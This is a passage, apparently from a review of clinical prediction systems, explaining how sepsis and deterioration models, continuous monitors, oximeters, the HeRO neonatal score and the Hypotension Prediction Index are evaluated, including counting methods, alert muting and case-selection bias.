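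*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing and freezing the information that was visible at the time of each prediction. It also warns that a model can pass this check and still be unsuitable for use before doctors recognise a condition. For example, a model that relies on lactate orders would pass because software can read an order as soon as the doctor signs it.

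### Running the system silently

Silent mode exposes the software to problems that a replay leaves out, such as late data entry, mismatched codes and broken data feeds. To capture their effects, the hospital must save each score and its inputs when the software issues the score. If researchers instead recalculate the scores from the warehouse at the end of the trial, they are again testing on stored data.

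A silent test of accuracy can take a long time when the outcome is rare. Ötles and colleagues ran their model for almost a year and still could not tell whether its AUROC had fallen. A test of the inputs is much quicker because it does not require any outcomes. After a few weeks, the hospital can extract the same patients' records from the warehouse and compare them with the live data feature by feature. Ötles and colleagues found that most changes to stored records occur within 30 days of discharge, so a second comparison after that would catch values that staff had since corrected.

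## How accuracy is counted when a system scores a patient hundreds of times

In a silent test, software that scores a patient every 15 minutes saves 672 scores in a week, but the patient either develops sepsis that week or does not. Before calculating sensitivity or AUROC, the researcher has to decide whether to count each stay or each score as one test. The same model can look excellent by one count and poor by the other, even when both calculations are correct.

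### Counting stays and counting scores

Encounter-level evaluation counts each stay once. The researcher takes the patient's highest score, ignoring any after sepsis began, and checks whether it reached the alert threshold. Prediction-level evaluation counts every score separately. A score that reaches the threshold is correct only if sepsis begins within a horizon the researcher sets, such as eight hours.

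Suppose software scores two patients every four hours and alerts when a score is 25 or higher. Patient A develops sepsis 22 hours after arriving. Patient B does not develop sepsis and goes home after the last score.

| Hours since arrival | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30 | 12 | 14 | 28 | 22 | – |
| Patient B | 8 | 10 | 27 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

At the encounter level, each patient's highest score counts. Patient A's is 30, a true alert, and patient B's is 27, a false one, so sensitivity is 100% and PPV is 50%. At the prediction level, with an eight-hour horizon, there are three alerts, and only A's score of 28 is correct. A's score of 30 counts as a false alarm because it came 18 hours before sepsis. A's score of 22 counts as a miss because it came two hours before sepsis. Sensitivity is therefore 50% and PPV is 33%.

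Papers use different terms and time horizons. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, which tests a model for deterioration on ordinary wards, uses the term "observation level" for counting each score separately, and its horizon is 24 hours.

### Different windows for patients with and without sepsis

Encounter-level scoring often judges patients with and without the condition over different periods. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both counts to Epic's second model, ESM v2, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. For the encounter-level count, they took each patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset if the patient had sepsis, and from the whole stay if not. This rule excludes patient A's early score of 30 but still counts B's score of 27 as a false alarm.

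The resulting sensitivity is the share of septic patients who had an alert in the eight hours before onset. The specificity is the share of other patients who never had an alert. Each figure makes sense separately, but Tuttle and colleagues argue that an AUROC built from both does not correspond to any decision a doctor has to make. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* describes a similar bias in studies that count true alarms only within a fixed horizon but false alarms over the whole recording. It suggests adjusting for time, so that 10 false alarms in one hour carry the same weight as 100 in ten hours.

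A model can look better or worse depending on how long patients stay, because every additional score is another chance of a false alarm. If a patient without sepsis had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold in any hour, and the hours were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 8% over eight hours and 52% over three days. A real patient's consecutive scores resemble each other, so the actual increase is smaller.

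In the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours. They had little time to set off a false alarm, which made the model look more accurate. In intensive care, the way scores were counted instead made a model look less accurate. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a neural network, trained on the public Boston database, on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. The researchers paired each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and ignored scores after the time at which the septic patient's illness began, so that both groups had similar numbers of scores. This adjustment raised the encounter-level AUROC by 0.08 in Berlin and by 0.04 on Boston patients.

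The same adjustment lowered the prediction-level AUROC by 0.06 on the Boston patients. The adjustment removed the hours before discharge, when patients without sepsis are usually stable and easy to score.

### From sensitivity and specificity to PPV

PPV can be worked out from sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and incidence (p), which is the share of stays with sepsis. In N stays:

true alerts = N × p × Se

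false alerts = N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N:

PPV = p × Se / [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)]

Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 3.3% of stays. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. For 1,000 stays:

1. 33 patients have sepsis and 967 do not.
2. The software flags 62% of the 33, which is about 20 true alerts, and misses 13 patients.
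3. It also flags 12.4% of the 967, which is about 120 false alerts.
4. PPV is 20 / 140, or about 14%. The study's own figure is 14.5%.

Dividing the false alerts by the true ones separates the rarity of the condition from the quality of the software:

false alerts per true alert = [(1 − p) / p] × [(1 − Sp) / Se]

Here the first bracket is 29.3 and the second is 0.2, which gives about six false alerts for every true one. The first bracket is much larger when each score is counted separately, because sepsis rarely begins in the next few hours. In the same hospitals, sepsis began within eight hours after only 0.38% of the hourly checks. At that incidence the first bracket is 262, so software with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 52 false alerts for every true one. Getting back to six would require a specificity of 98.6% with no loss of sensitivity.

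The AUROC, also called the C-statistic, cannot show any of this because it does not depend on p. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) object to it for that reason in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*. They put the frequency of deterioration on hospital wards at 0.02 per patient-day and consider the AUROC misleading for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a score.

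### ESM v2 in live use at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports the accuracy of ESM v2 on live data both by encounter and by single score. The study covers 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters between August 2023 and March 2025, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis under Sepsis-3. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, and staff saw the model's alerts. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of septic patients at the encounter level, and they kept that threshold when they counted single scores.

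| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Per encounter** | | | | |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| **Per score, 4-hour horizon** | | | | |
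| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| High scores per correct one | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| **Per score, 12-hour horizon** | | | | |
| High scores per correct one | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Sensitivity is lower at the prediction level, where each score in the last four hours has to be above the threshold to count as correct. At the encounter level, one high score at any time before onset is enough to catch a patient.

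The last row gives the number of high scores for each correct one, which is 69 at Michigan. The researchers describe this as the number of alerts a hospital would have to manage or silence to catch one case of sepsis. If every high score produced an alert, the number for each patient caught could be several times larger, because a patient scored every 15 minutes can contribute up to 16 correct scores in the four hours before onset.

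Lengthening the horizon improves the PPV because more alerts count as correct. An alert ten hours before sepsis is false with a four-hour horizon but correct with a twelve-hour one. A longer horizon usually worsens the AUROC, because the model must also score patients many hours from onset above patients who never develop sepsis, and the two groups may look much the same. At Emory, the AUROC was 0.86 with a four-hour horizon, 0.84 with a twelve-hour one, and 0.76 when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

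A hospital cannot copy another hospital's threshold. The suggested starting value of 25 would catch more than 60% of septic patients at Oregon, Emory and MetroHealth, but fewer than 60% at Michigan. The model also ranked patients better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, than at the two large referral hospitals, where most of it began later. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital group, where their prediction-level AUROC with an eight-hour horizon was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, so patients with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart.

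The four health systems also ran the older model, ESM v1, silently on the same patients. At the same sensitivity, its PPV was between 7% and 14%, and its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. ESM v2 did better at every site and threshold. Because both models scored the same patients, differences in case mix cannot explain this. However, ESM v2 had the advantage of being tuned locally and trained on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to judge it.

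ESM v1 had performed poorly when researchers excluded scores recorded after doctors first suspected sepsis, so the four-system study ran a similar test on ESM v2. It reset each septic patient's event time to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a body-fluid culture if that order came before onset. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The median lead time over clinicians was 7.1 hours at Michigan, 3.4 at Oregon, 1.4 at Emory and 3.2 at MetroHealth. These medians exclude the 40% of septic patients whom the model missed. At Oregon, a quarter of the patients it caught had no lead time.

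As in the Houston study of ESM v1, live alerts may have influenced which patients met the definition of sepsis. The researchers think this effect was small. The rate of sepsis did not change when ESM v2 went live, and ESM v1 alerts were already part of the same routine. Silent testing would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

### An AUROC of 0.86 that becomes 0.62

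Tuttle and colleagues used silent data from three Boston-area hospitals, collected between August and October 2024. Of 31,951 stays, 1,049 involved sepsis. The hospitals had not tuned the model. Its encounter-level AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four tuned versions. The median lead time for the sepsis patients it flagged was two hours.

For the prediction-level count, the researchers checked every patient once an hour, starting two hours after admission. At each check they took the highest score from the previous two hours, then looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the average PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six at the encounter level.

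In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. But the averages include every hour up to three and a half days, and in the later hours very few of the thousands of patients still in the hospital were about to develop sepsis.

### How muting hides alerts

Hospitals rarely let software repeat an alert every 15 minutes. They usually mute it for some hours after it fires, which reduces interruptions but can suppress a useful warning. Suppose an alert fires at 10:00, a nurse finds nothing wrong, and the software stays quiet until 18:00. The patient worsens that afternoon and meets the definition of sepsis at 20:00. With an eight-hour horizon, the 10:00 alert counts as false because it fired ten hours early. Muting also blocked any alerts between noon and 18:00, which would have counted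 as correct.

When Tuttle and colleagues added eight hours of muting to their calculation, the average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Their supplement gives the counts at each time point:

| Hours since admission | Patients checked | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26,498 | 200 | 3,401 | 142 | 58% |
| 12 | 10,063 | 4 | 79 | 37 | 10% |
| 24 | 8,760 | 2 | 34 | 24 | 8% |

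Early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and Tuttle and colleagues believe these alarms silence the later, useful ones. They describe the AUROC of 0.53 as essentially no better than chance.

The AUROC of 0.53 understates how informative the alerts were. With muting, the average sensitivity was 7% and the average specificity 99%. The mean of those two numbers is 0.53, which is the AUROC of a system that gives only a yes or a no, so the researchers seem to have calculated it from the alerts rather than the underlying scores. An AUROC calculated this way will be close to 0.5 for any system that alerts rarely. The alerts that remained after muting had a PPV of 4%, about ten times the 0.38% incidence.

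The counting rule also exaggerates the number of misses. If an alert fires at 13:00 and sepsis begins at 20:00, the alert correctly gives the nurse seven hours' notice. But the software is then muted for the rest of the afternoon, and each hourly check in that time counts as a miss. A sensitivity of 7% therefore does not mean that 93% of septic patients went without a warning. To find out how many patients muting harms, a researcher would have to count those whose only alert came too early to be useful.

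Muting reduces the number of alerts but cannot make them more accurate. In the Berlin study, a threshold that flagged 80% of the scores before sepsis produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis, or 11 an hour in a 20-bed unit. Four hours of muting reduced this to 0.14 per patient, or about three an hour in the unit. Alarms for each septic patient fell in almost the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour. In the four-system study, eight hours of muting also greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low.

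Muting alarms for a shorter time loses less information. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* (2019) describes a system that mutes alarms for only 30 minutes. If the patient's circulation fails and recovers during that time, the system resets so that it can warn of another failure. This suits an intensive-care unit, where a nurse is always close by, but a ward patient whose score stayed high could trigger up to 16 alerts in an eight-hour shift.

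### Why the prediction-level results disagree

ESM v2 had a prediction-level AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 at the four health systems and 0.62 in the hospitals near Boston. The four-system study used horizons of four and twelve hours, and Tuttle and colleagues used eight. This difference does not explain the gap, because Dutta and colleagues also used eight hours and obtained 0.84.

Local tuning probably explains some of the difference, since only Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned model. But that model did as well as the tuned ones at the encounter level, and it is hard to see why a lack of tuning would reduce accuracy only on the other count.

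The three studies may also have defined sepsis differently. All of them name Sepsis-3, but Tuttle and colleagues write that they looked for a two-point rise in qSOFA instead of the full SOFA score. If they did, their cases were a different group of patients. The mention of qSOFA may be a mistake, though, because they found sepsis in 3.3% of stays, the same share as in the four-system study.

Averaging by hour is a more convincing explanation. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival. If a researcher pools all the scores, ranking patients in their second hour above patients in their third day raises the model's measured accuracy. Tuttle and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing patients only with others who had been in hospital for equally long. Their test is harder, and closer to a nurse's decision about which patient on a ward to see first. Its results are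 also less stable, because some later hours included only a handful of septic patients.

The AUROC of 0.62, like the 0.53, may describe yes-or-no alerts. If 2.5% of checks produced an alert, which is within the range reported for the hours after the first two, a PPV of 4% and an incidence of 0.38% would give a sensitivity of about 26% and a specificity of about 98%, which average 0.62. This is a rough reconstruction from averages, but if it is right, the 0.62 should not be compared with the 0.75 to 0.86, which describe the full range of scores.

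The two counts sometimes give similar results. On the Berlin patients, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.67 at the prediction level with a six-hour horizon, and a similar AUROC at the encounter level before the researchers matched lengths of stay.

### Choosing a count to fit the use

Encounter-level scoring suits a hospital that will act once per patient, for example by putting anyone who crosses the threshold on a list for a sepsis nurse to review. With the PPV of 13% to 26% found at the four health systems, the nurse would review between four and eight patients for each one who develops sepsis. The PPV does not indicate when during the stay sepsis will develop.

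If an alert interrupts a nurse and calls for an immediate assessment, the relevant figure is the chance that sepsis will begin soon after that alert. Only a prediction-level PPV gives this, and the horizon has to match what the nurse is expected to do. A 24-hour horizon would count alerts as correct even if they came long before there was anything to treat. Even a well-chosen horizon has an abrupt cutoff. With an eight-hour horizon, an alert seven hours and 59 minutes before onset counts as correct, while one two minutes earlier counts as false. The Berlin researchers describe a 2019 sepsis-prediction competition whose organisers made the cutoff more gradual by giving each prediction a reward or penalty that changed with its timing.

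When a system mutes repeat alerts, its accuracy is best measured by counting both events and alarms. The circulatory failure system was judged by the share of failures preceded by at least one alarm and the share of alarms followed by a failure within eight hours. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) calls these measures event recall and alarm precision. A patient with a timely alarm counts as detected even if the system then stays silent, and every alarm that staff receive counts as right or wrong. Several correct alarms can belong to one event, so a hospital also needs the total number of alarms per day to judge the workload.

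## Systems that read continuous signals

In the night-shift example, the nurse's count of 26 breaths a minute took 59 minutes to reach the software. A sensor on the man's chest could have sent the reading within a minute or two. Sensor-driven systems also record far more of what happens to a patient, but they produce errors that a nurse would have noticed, such as a reading from a loose sensor.

### From sensor to alarm

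A monitor that warns of low blood pressure during surgery might work in six steps:

1. Sensor: a catheter in an artery carries the pressure of the blood to a gauge, which turns it into a voltage.
2. Sampling: the monitor measures the voltage about 100 times a second, often enough to draw the shape of each heartbeat.
3. Artefact rejection: the software discards stretches that cannot be real, such as the spike that appears when someone flushes the line.
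4. Time window: it averages the remaining beats over 20 seconds.
5. Feature or threshold: it compares the average with a fixed limit, or it calculates features of the wave's shape and puts them into a formula.
6. Alarm: it sounds immediately, or it waits to see whether the reading stays beyond the limit.

The length of the time window over which a system summarizes a signal determines which events remain in the data. If a wearable stores only the average heart rate for each minute, a patient with an irregular rhythm and a patient with a steady pulse may both show 84. A shorter window preserves more brief events, along with brief errors. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical wards, calculated warning scores from wearable sensors and found that the number of alarms rose quickly as the window shortened. The thresholds of 3 and 4 that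 other studies recommend for ward patients gave the most false alarms, and the researchers suggest 5 instead. A hospital that connects a sensor to an existing score may therefore need a new threshold.

The rule for sending alerts can matter as much as the sensor. The 2026 review *From perception to response* describes SensiumVitals, a wearable system that sent an alert to nurses' phones when a patient's breathing rate stayed outside the range of 8 to 24 breaths per minute for at least 14 minutes. Suppose the man's breathing rate rose above 24 at 01:50 and stayed there. The system would have sent an alert at 02:04, six minutes before the nurse counted his breaths and 71 minutes before the hospital software's alerts at 03:15.

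### What only a continuous signal shows

A nurse who checks a patient every four to eight hours records three to six sets of measurements a day, while a wearable that reports every minute records 1,440. If a patient's oxygen drops for ten minutes at a random time, the chance that a nurse's check falls within the drop is about 4% (10 in 240) with checks every four hours and about 2% with checks every eight. The real chance may be lower, because a nurse's visit can wake a sleeping patient, who then breathes more deeply.

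*From perception to response* cites a study of patients recovering from abdominal surgery in which continuous monitoring found oxygen saturation below 92% in 98% of patients, while routine checks found it in 16%. In 52% of patients, saturation stayed below 85% for more than ten minutes. Some of these episodes may have been errors from a slipped probe, and others may have done no harm. According to the review, studies did not consistently report whether the extra episodes led anyone to examine or treat the patient.

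Other events last for seconds. Atrial fibrillation, a common disturbance of heart rhythm in which the gaps between beats vary irregularly, can come and go between two checks, and a pulse rate on a chart doesn't reveal it. A patient who stops breathing for 20 seconds and then takes several quick breaths may have a normal breath count for that minute. Heart rate variability, the small changes in the gap from one beat to the next, appears only in the continuous trace.

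A raw signal also contains no doctors' orders. A model that reads an arterial trace cannot learn that a lactate test usually comes before a diagnosis of sepsis, so it avoids the leakage that affected ESM v1. Doctors' actions still affect the signal, though. If an anaesthetist gives a drug that raises blood pressure, the trace shows the rise without recording that a drug was given.

### What the signal lacks

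A pulse of 120 may come from pain, fever, bleeding or a short walk, and the trace alone may not show which. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring*, a 2025 review of newborn care, lists temperature, salts in the blood, low oxygen and hormones among the things that change a heartbeat. The monitor also lacks the patient's laboratory results and medical history. Unless someone connects it to the medication list, it cannot account for the effects of drugs such as beta blockers.

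Even experts find a trace hard to interpret without this information. In *Detecting Patient Deterioration Early Using Continuous Heart rate and Respiratory rate Measurements*, two intensive-care physicians looked at sensor data from hospital patients with COVID-19 and marked the points where they would have wanted an alarm. They marked 62 points but chose the same point only six times. Of the 62, 13 (21%) came within four hours of an event in the patient's record, such as an increase in oxygen. The researchers counted the other 49 as false alarms, although some could have been real changes that staff never recorded.

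### Lost contact and false alarms

Many alarms are about the equipment. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* counted 6,571 alarms, of which 71.5% concerned the state of the monitor and 28.5% the state of the patient. The two most common technical causes were detached heart-monitor leads (1,462 alarms, lasting 33 seconds on average) and detached oximeter probes (1,430 alarms, lasting 43 seconds on average). The most common alarm about a patient, for low oxygen, lasted 27 seconds on average, so many of these alarms probably stopped before a nurse could reach the bed.

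Wearables can also produce many false or technical alerts. At one site, 878 of SensiumVitals' 972 alerts (90.3%) were technical. Two reviewers checked the other 94 against the patients' records and judged 33 true and 41 false, but could not decide about 20. Only about one alert in 30 was confirmed as true, even though the system waited 14 minutes before reporting an abnormal reading. The wearable also can't monitor a patient while its sensor is off or disconnected, and staff who rely on it may check the patient less often.

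Reviews often quote very high rates of useless alarms in intensive care, such as the range of 72% to 99% in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026). That range covers alarms that are non-actionable or clinically irrelevant, so it is not a rate of false alarms. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* explains that a false alarm comes from a wrong measurement, while a non-actionable alarm comes from a correct measurement that needs no response. Better artefact rejection would prevent the false alarm that sounds when a nurse turns a patient and the sensor records the movement as a racing heart. It would not prevent the non-actionable alarm that sounds when the patient's pulse really does rise to 125 for a minute during the turn and then settles.

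Staff can change the alarm limits or lengthen the delay, but they often leave the limits as they are. In the gynaecological unit, staff had changed the factory limit for only 1.9% of the alarms about patients. A longer delay can be dangerous, because a patient whose heart has stopped cannot wait 14 minutes. A system therefore needs a different delay for each type of danger.

False alarms can also cause alert fatigue. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 69 of 92 nurses and nursing technicians surveyed in São Paulo said that frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response. These are opinions rather than measured response times. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* cites an estimate that only 5% to 13% of monitor alarms lead to a clinical response.

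### Oximeters and darker skin

Movement and loose probes cause intermittent errors, but a pulse oximeter can also be consistently wrong in the same direction. The device shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates oxygen saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and many oximeters read too high in people with darker skin.

If a patient's true oxygen saturation is 89% but the oximeter shows 92%, an alarm set to sound below 92% does not go off, and NEWS2 gives two points instead of three. A record-trained model that uses the reading has the same error in its input. Nobody can find the error in the stored data unless staff also measured oxygen in a blood sample at about the same time.

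Researchers at Mass General Brigham found a related problem in sleep apnoea, in which people repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too little during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that they first identified breathing events from airflow, then checked how many also met an oxygen-based standard. Roughly 20% fewer of these events met the oxygen standard in Black participants than in white ones. If the standard depends on the size of the drop in oxygen, an oximeter that always read three points too high would not explain this difference, because it would show a fall from 95% to 91% as one from 98% to 94%. The error may grow as oxygen falls, which would make each drop look smaller. The size of the actual drops may also have differed between the groups.

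Regulators have long known about the problem. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues, who date the first reports to nearly 40 years ago. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which recommends stronger testing before a company sells a new oximeter. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, companies should test more people, classify their skin on the Monk Skin Tone scale and measure skin colour with an instrument.

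The draft is less demanding for oximeters already on sale. Undark (2025) reports that their makers can choose to submit accuracy data, which the FDA intends to review within 30 days. The FDA also recommends a label statement for devices shown to be accurate across skin tones and proposes a public list of those devices. Hospitals could use the list when buying new oximeters, but they would still have their old ones.

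Van Alstin wrote in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters* that the FDA expected to finish the guidance in 2025. In late June 2026, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still listed only the draft, which will replace guidance from 2013 once it is final. Some companies have not waited for the final version. Medtronic announced in 2026 that the FDA had cleared a Nellcor oximeter with a new processor, which the company says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

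### Heart-rate monitoring for sepsis in newborns

Very premature babies often develop sepsis days or weeks after birth, and the first outward signs are vague. The pattern of their heartbeats also changes, as the heart rate becomes unusually steady apart from brief drops called decelerations. Their average heart rate changes much less and is little help in detecting sepsis. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* reports that it rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute in the hours around a diagnosis.

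These drops make the pattern hard to measure. The usual measure of variability is the standard deviation, which shows how far readings typically lie from their average. Suppose a healthy baby's heart rate is 150 in 30 readings and 170 in another 30, which gives a standard deviation of 10. A sick baby's heart rate is 160 in 57 readings but drops to 100 in the other three, which gives a standard deviation of 13. The sick baby's heart rate therefore appears more variable.

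The HeRO score, also called the heart rate characteristics index, deals with this by combining three measures. One detects low variability. The second, sample asymmetry, detects decelerations by comparing slowing with speeding up. The third, sample entropy, measures how irregular the heart rate is. In its standard form, the software looks for pairs of short stretches of the trace that resemble each other, and counts how many pairs still match when each stretch is one beat longer:

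sample entropy = −ln(pairs that still match / pairs that matched at first)

If 80 of 100 pairs still match, the result is 0.22, which indicates a predictable rhythm. If only 20 still match, it is 1.61.

A logistic regression combines the three measures into a score that estimates the baby's risk of a sepsis diagnosis in the next 24 hours, as a multiple of the usual risk. If the usual risk were 1%, a score of 3 would mean a 3% risk. The developers fitted the regression to past cases, so HeRO is learned from data as well as sensor-driven. They then tested it at a second hospital.

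The developers then ran a randomised trial with 3,003 babies of very low birth weight in nine intensive-care units. Staff could see the score for one group but not the other. The developers write in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* that the system had no alarm or threshold and that staff did not have to respond to the score. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports that 10.2% of babies died within 120 days without the display and 8.1% with it (p = 0.04), or one fewer death for every 48 babies monitored.

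This is unusually strong evidence for a warning system, because it comes from comparing deaths between randomised groups rather than from measuring accuracy. But the size of the effect is uncertain. With about 1,500 babies in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about four percentage points. Staff also knew which babies had a visible score and may have watched them more closely as a result.

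Among babies who developed sepsis, the death rate fell from 20% to 12%. This larger difference fits the developers' view that the score saved babies by revealing sepsis earlier, but it is also easier to distort. If a rising score led doctors to order more blood cultures, they may have found more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among babies with sepsis even if no baby lived longer. The death rates of 10.2% and 8.1% avoid this problem because they include every baby.

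In later analyses of the trial, the developers reported shorter hospital stays and fewer developmental problems. *Noninvasive Tools to Predict Necrotizing Enterocolitis in Infants with Congenital Heart Diseases* describes the same loss of variability and the same decelerations before necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. A high score is therefore a reason to examine the baby, but it does not identify the illness. *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis* adds that the probability of a high score being right depends strongly on how early the baby was born.

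More recent data on 301 sepsis episodes confirmed by blood culture indicate that the change in average heart rate also depends on the cause of the infection. Some hospitals also use laboratory results. *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* (Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues, 2022) describes a guideline, adopted by a Rotterdam hospital in 2018, that combines heart-rate monitoring with blood tests for inflammation.

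### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Low blood pressure (hypotension) during surgery often precedes kidney and heart damage. Anaesthetists usually watch the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, and many try to keep it at 65 mmHg or above. The Hypotension Prediction Index is meant to warn them before the pressure falls below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Edwards Lifesciences developed the index and sold it until September 2024, when the medical-device company BD bought that part of its business.

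The index is a logistic regression based on the shape of the arterial pressure wave. Its developers examined 3,022 features of the wave and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. Edwards did not publish the full formula. The monitor shows a number from 0 to 100 and updates it every 20 seconds. It sounds an alarm at 85, and if the number stays there for 40 seconds, a message on the screen suggests treatment.

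According to Physician's Weekly (2018), the developers trained the index on stored recordings from 1,334 patients, with 25,461 episodes of hypotension. They tested it on prospectively collected data from another 204 patients at a hospital. In that test, the AUROC five minutes before hypotension was 0.95.

### How the choice of cases inflated the accuracy

In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) questioned published results in which the index, at one threshold, appeared to catch more than 60% of episodes with a specificity of about 100%, meaning almost no false alarms. The editorial *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, in the same journal, called such accuracy unlikely because bleeding, anaesthetic drugs and the surgeon's actions can all lower blood pressure suddenly.

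Enevoldsen and Vistisen found a probable explanation in how the developers had chosen their examples. For an example of coming hypotension, they took a reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at that moment. For an example of no hypotension, they took the middle of a 30-minute period in which the pressure never fell to 75 or below. The table shows what this did to four imaginary patients:

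| Pressure now (mmHg) | What happens next | Included in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | Stays near 88 | Yes, as no hypotension |
| 88 | Falls to 60 | Yes, as hypotension |
| 72 | Falls to 60 | Yes, as hypotension |
| 72 | Stays near 72 | No |

The developers left out every patient like the last one, so every remaining reading below 75 came before hypotension. A formula could classify all of those readings correctly by checking whether the current pressure was below 75, and using other features of the wave could only make its results worse.

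Later data from Edwards and its collaborators show how much leaving out patients can inflate the PPV. Among 1,210 patients with an arterial line, only 18% of readings of exactly 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. If a researcher removes the other 82% of these readings, a reading of 72 seems to predict hypotension with a PPV of 100% instead of 18%.

*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025) classes this as data leakage, because the developers used the outcome to decide which readings to include. An anaesthetist who sees a pressure of 72 does not know whether it will stay there, so they cannot leave out the patients whose pressure will. The number of excluded patients also varies between hospitals. In *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension* (2025), 49% of the periods without hypotension at Karolinska, in Sweden,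 had a pressure between 65 and 75, compared with 18% to 20% in two other datasets.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen illustrated the effect with simulated pressures. When they removed readings below 75 from the group without hypotension, the AUROC rose and the curve took on the same odd shape as the published one. A simulation cannot prove what happened inside a secret formula, but they also found that three of eight later studies of the index had chosen cases in the same way. Three more had the same odd curve and did not explain how they chose cases. One study that avoided the problem had an AUROC of 0.77, though it included only 77 episodes.

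### The maker's reply

Edwards and its collaborators responded with a much larger analysis, *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024), which used about 4.2 million readings from 2,022 patients. Five of the 14 authors were Edwards employees by publication. The researchers first chose cases in the old way, then repeated the analysis using every usable reading outside an episode of hypotension and checking what happened next. For patients with an arterial line, the AUROC for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead fell from 0.957 to 0.923. The researchers concluded that the index predicts hypotension accurately with either method.

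However, the current pressure alone had an AUROC of 0.932 in the same analysis. The 23-feature index ranked patients no better than this pressure reading, which was already displayed on the monitor.

Davies and colleagues argued that this comparison is unfair to the index, partly because any measurement predicts its own future well. Pressure, for example, has to pass through 70 on its way to 65, and heart rate predicted a heart rate below 60 ten minutes later with an AUROC of 0.97. This is true, but it does not help the index, because anaesthetists already have the current pressure. A new product has to predict better than the current pressure does, however easy the task.

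They also denied that the index merely copies the pressure. Pressure is not one of the 23 features, and when the pressure was 75, the index ranged from 7 to 98. Variation in pressure explained 77% of the variation in the index, so the index contains some other information, but that information did not improve the AUROC. The range of 7 to 98 shows only the most extreme values among millions of readings, and a pressure of 75 lies at the edge of the zone where the selection problem begins.

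Davies and colleagues' most practical argument is that anaesthetists who treated every patient whose pressure reached 72 would treat 82% of them needlessly. They also cite evidence linking higher doses of pressure-raising drugs to worse outcomes. This argument favours the index only if its alarms are correct more often than the 72 threshold.

### The index against a plain pressure alarm

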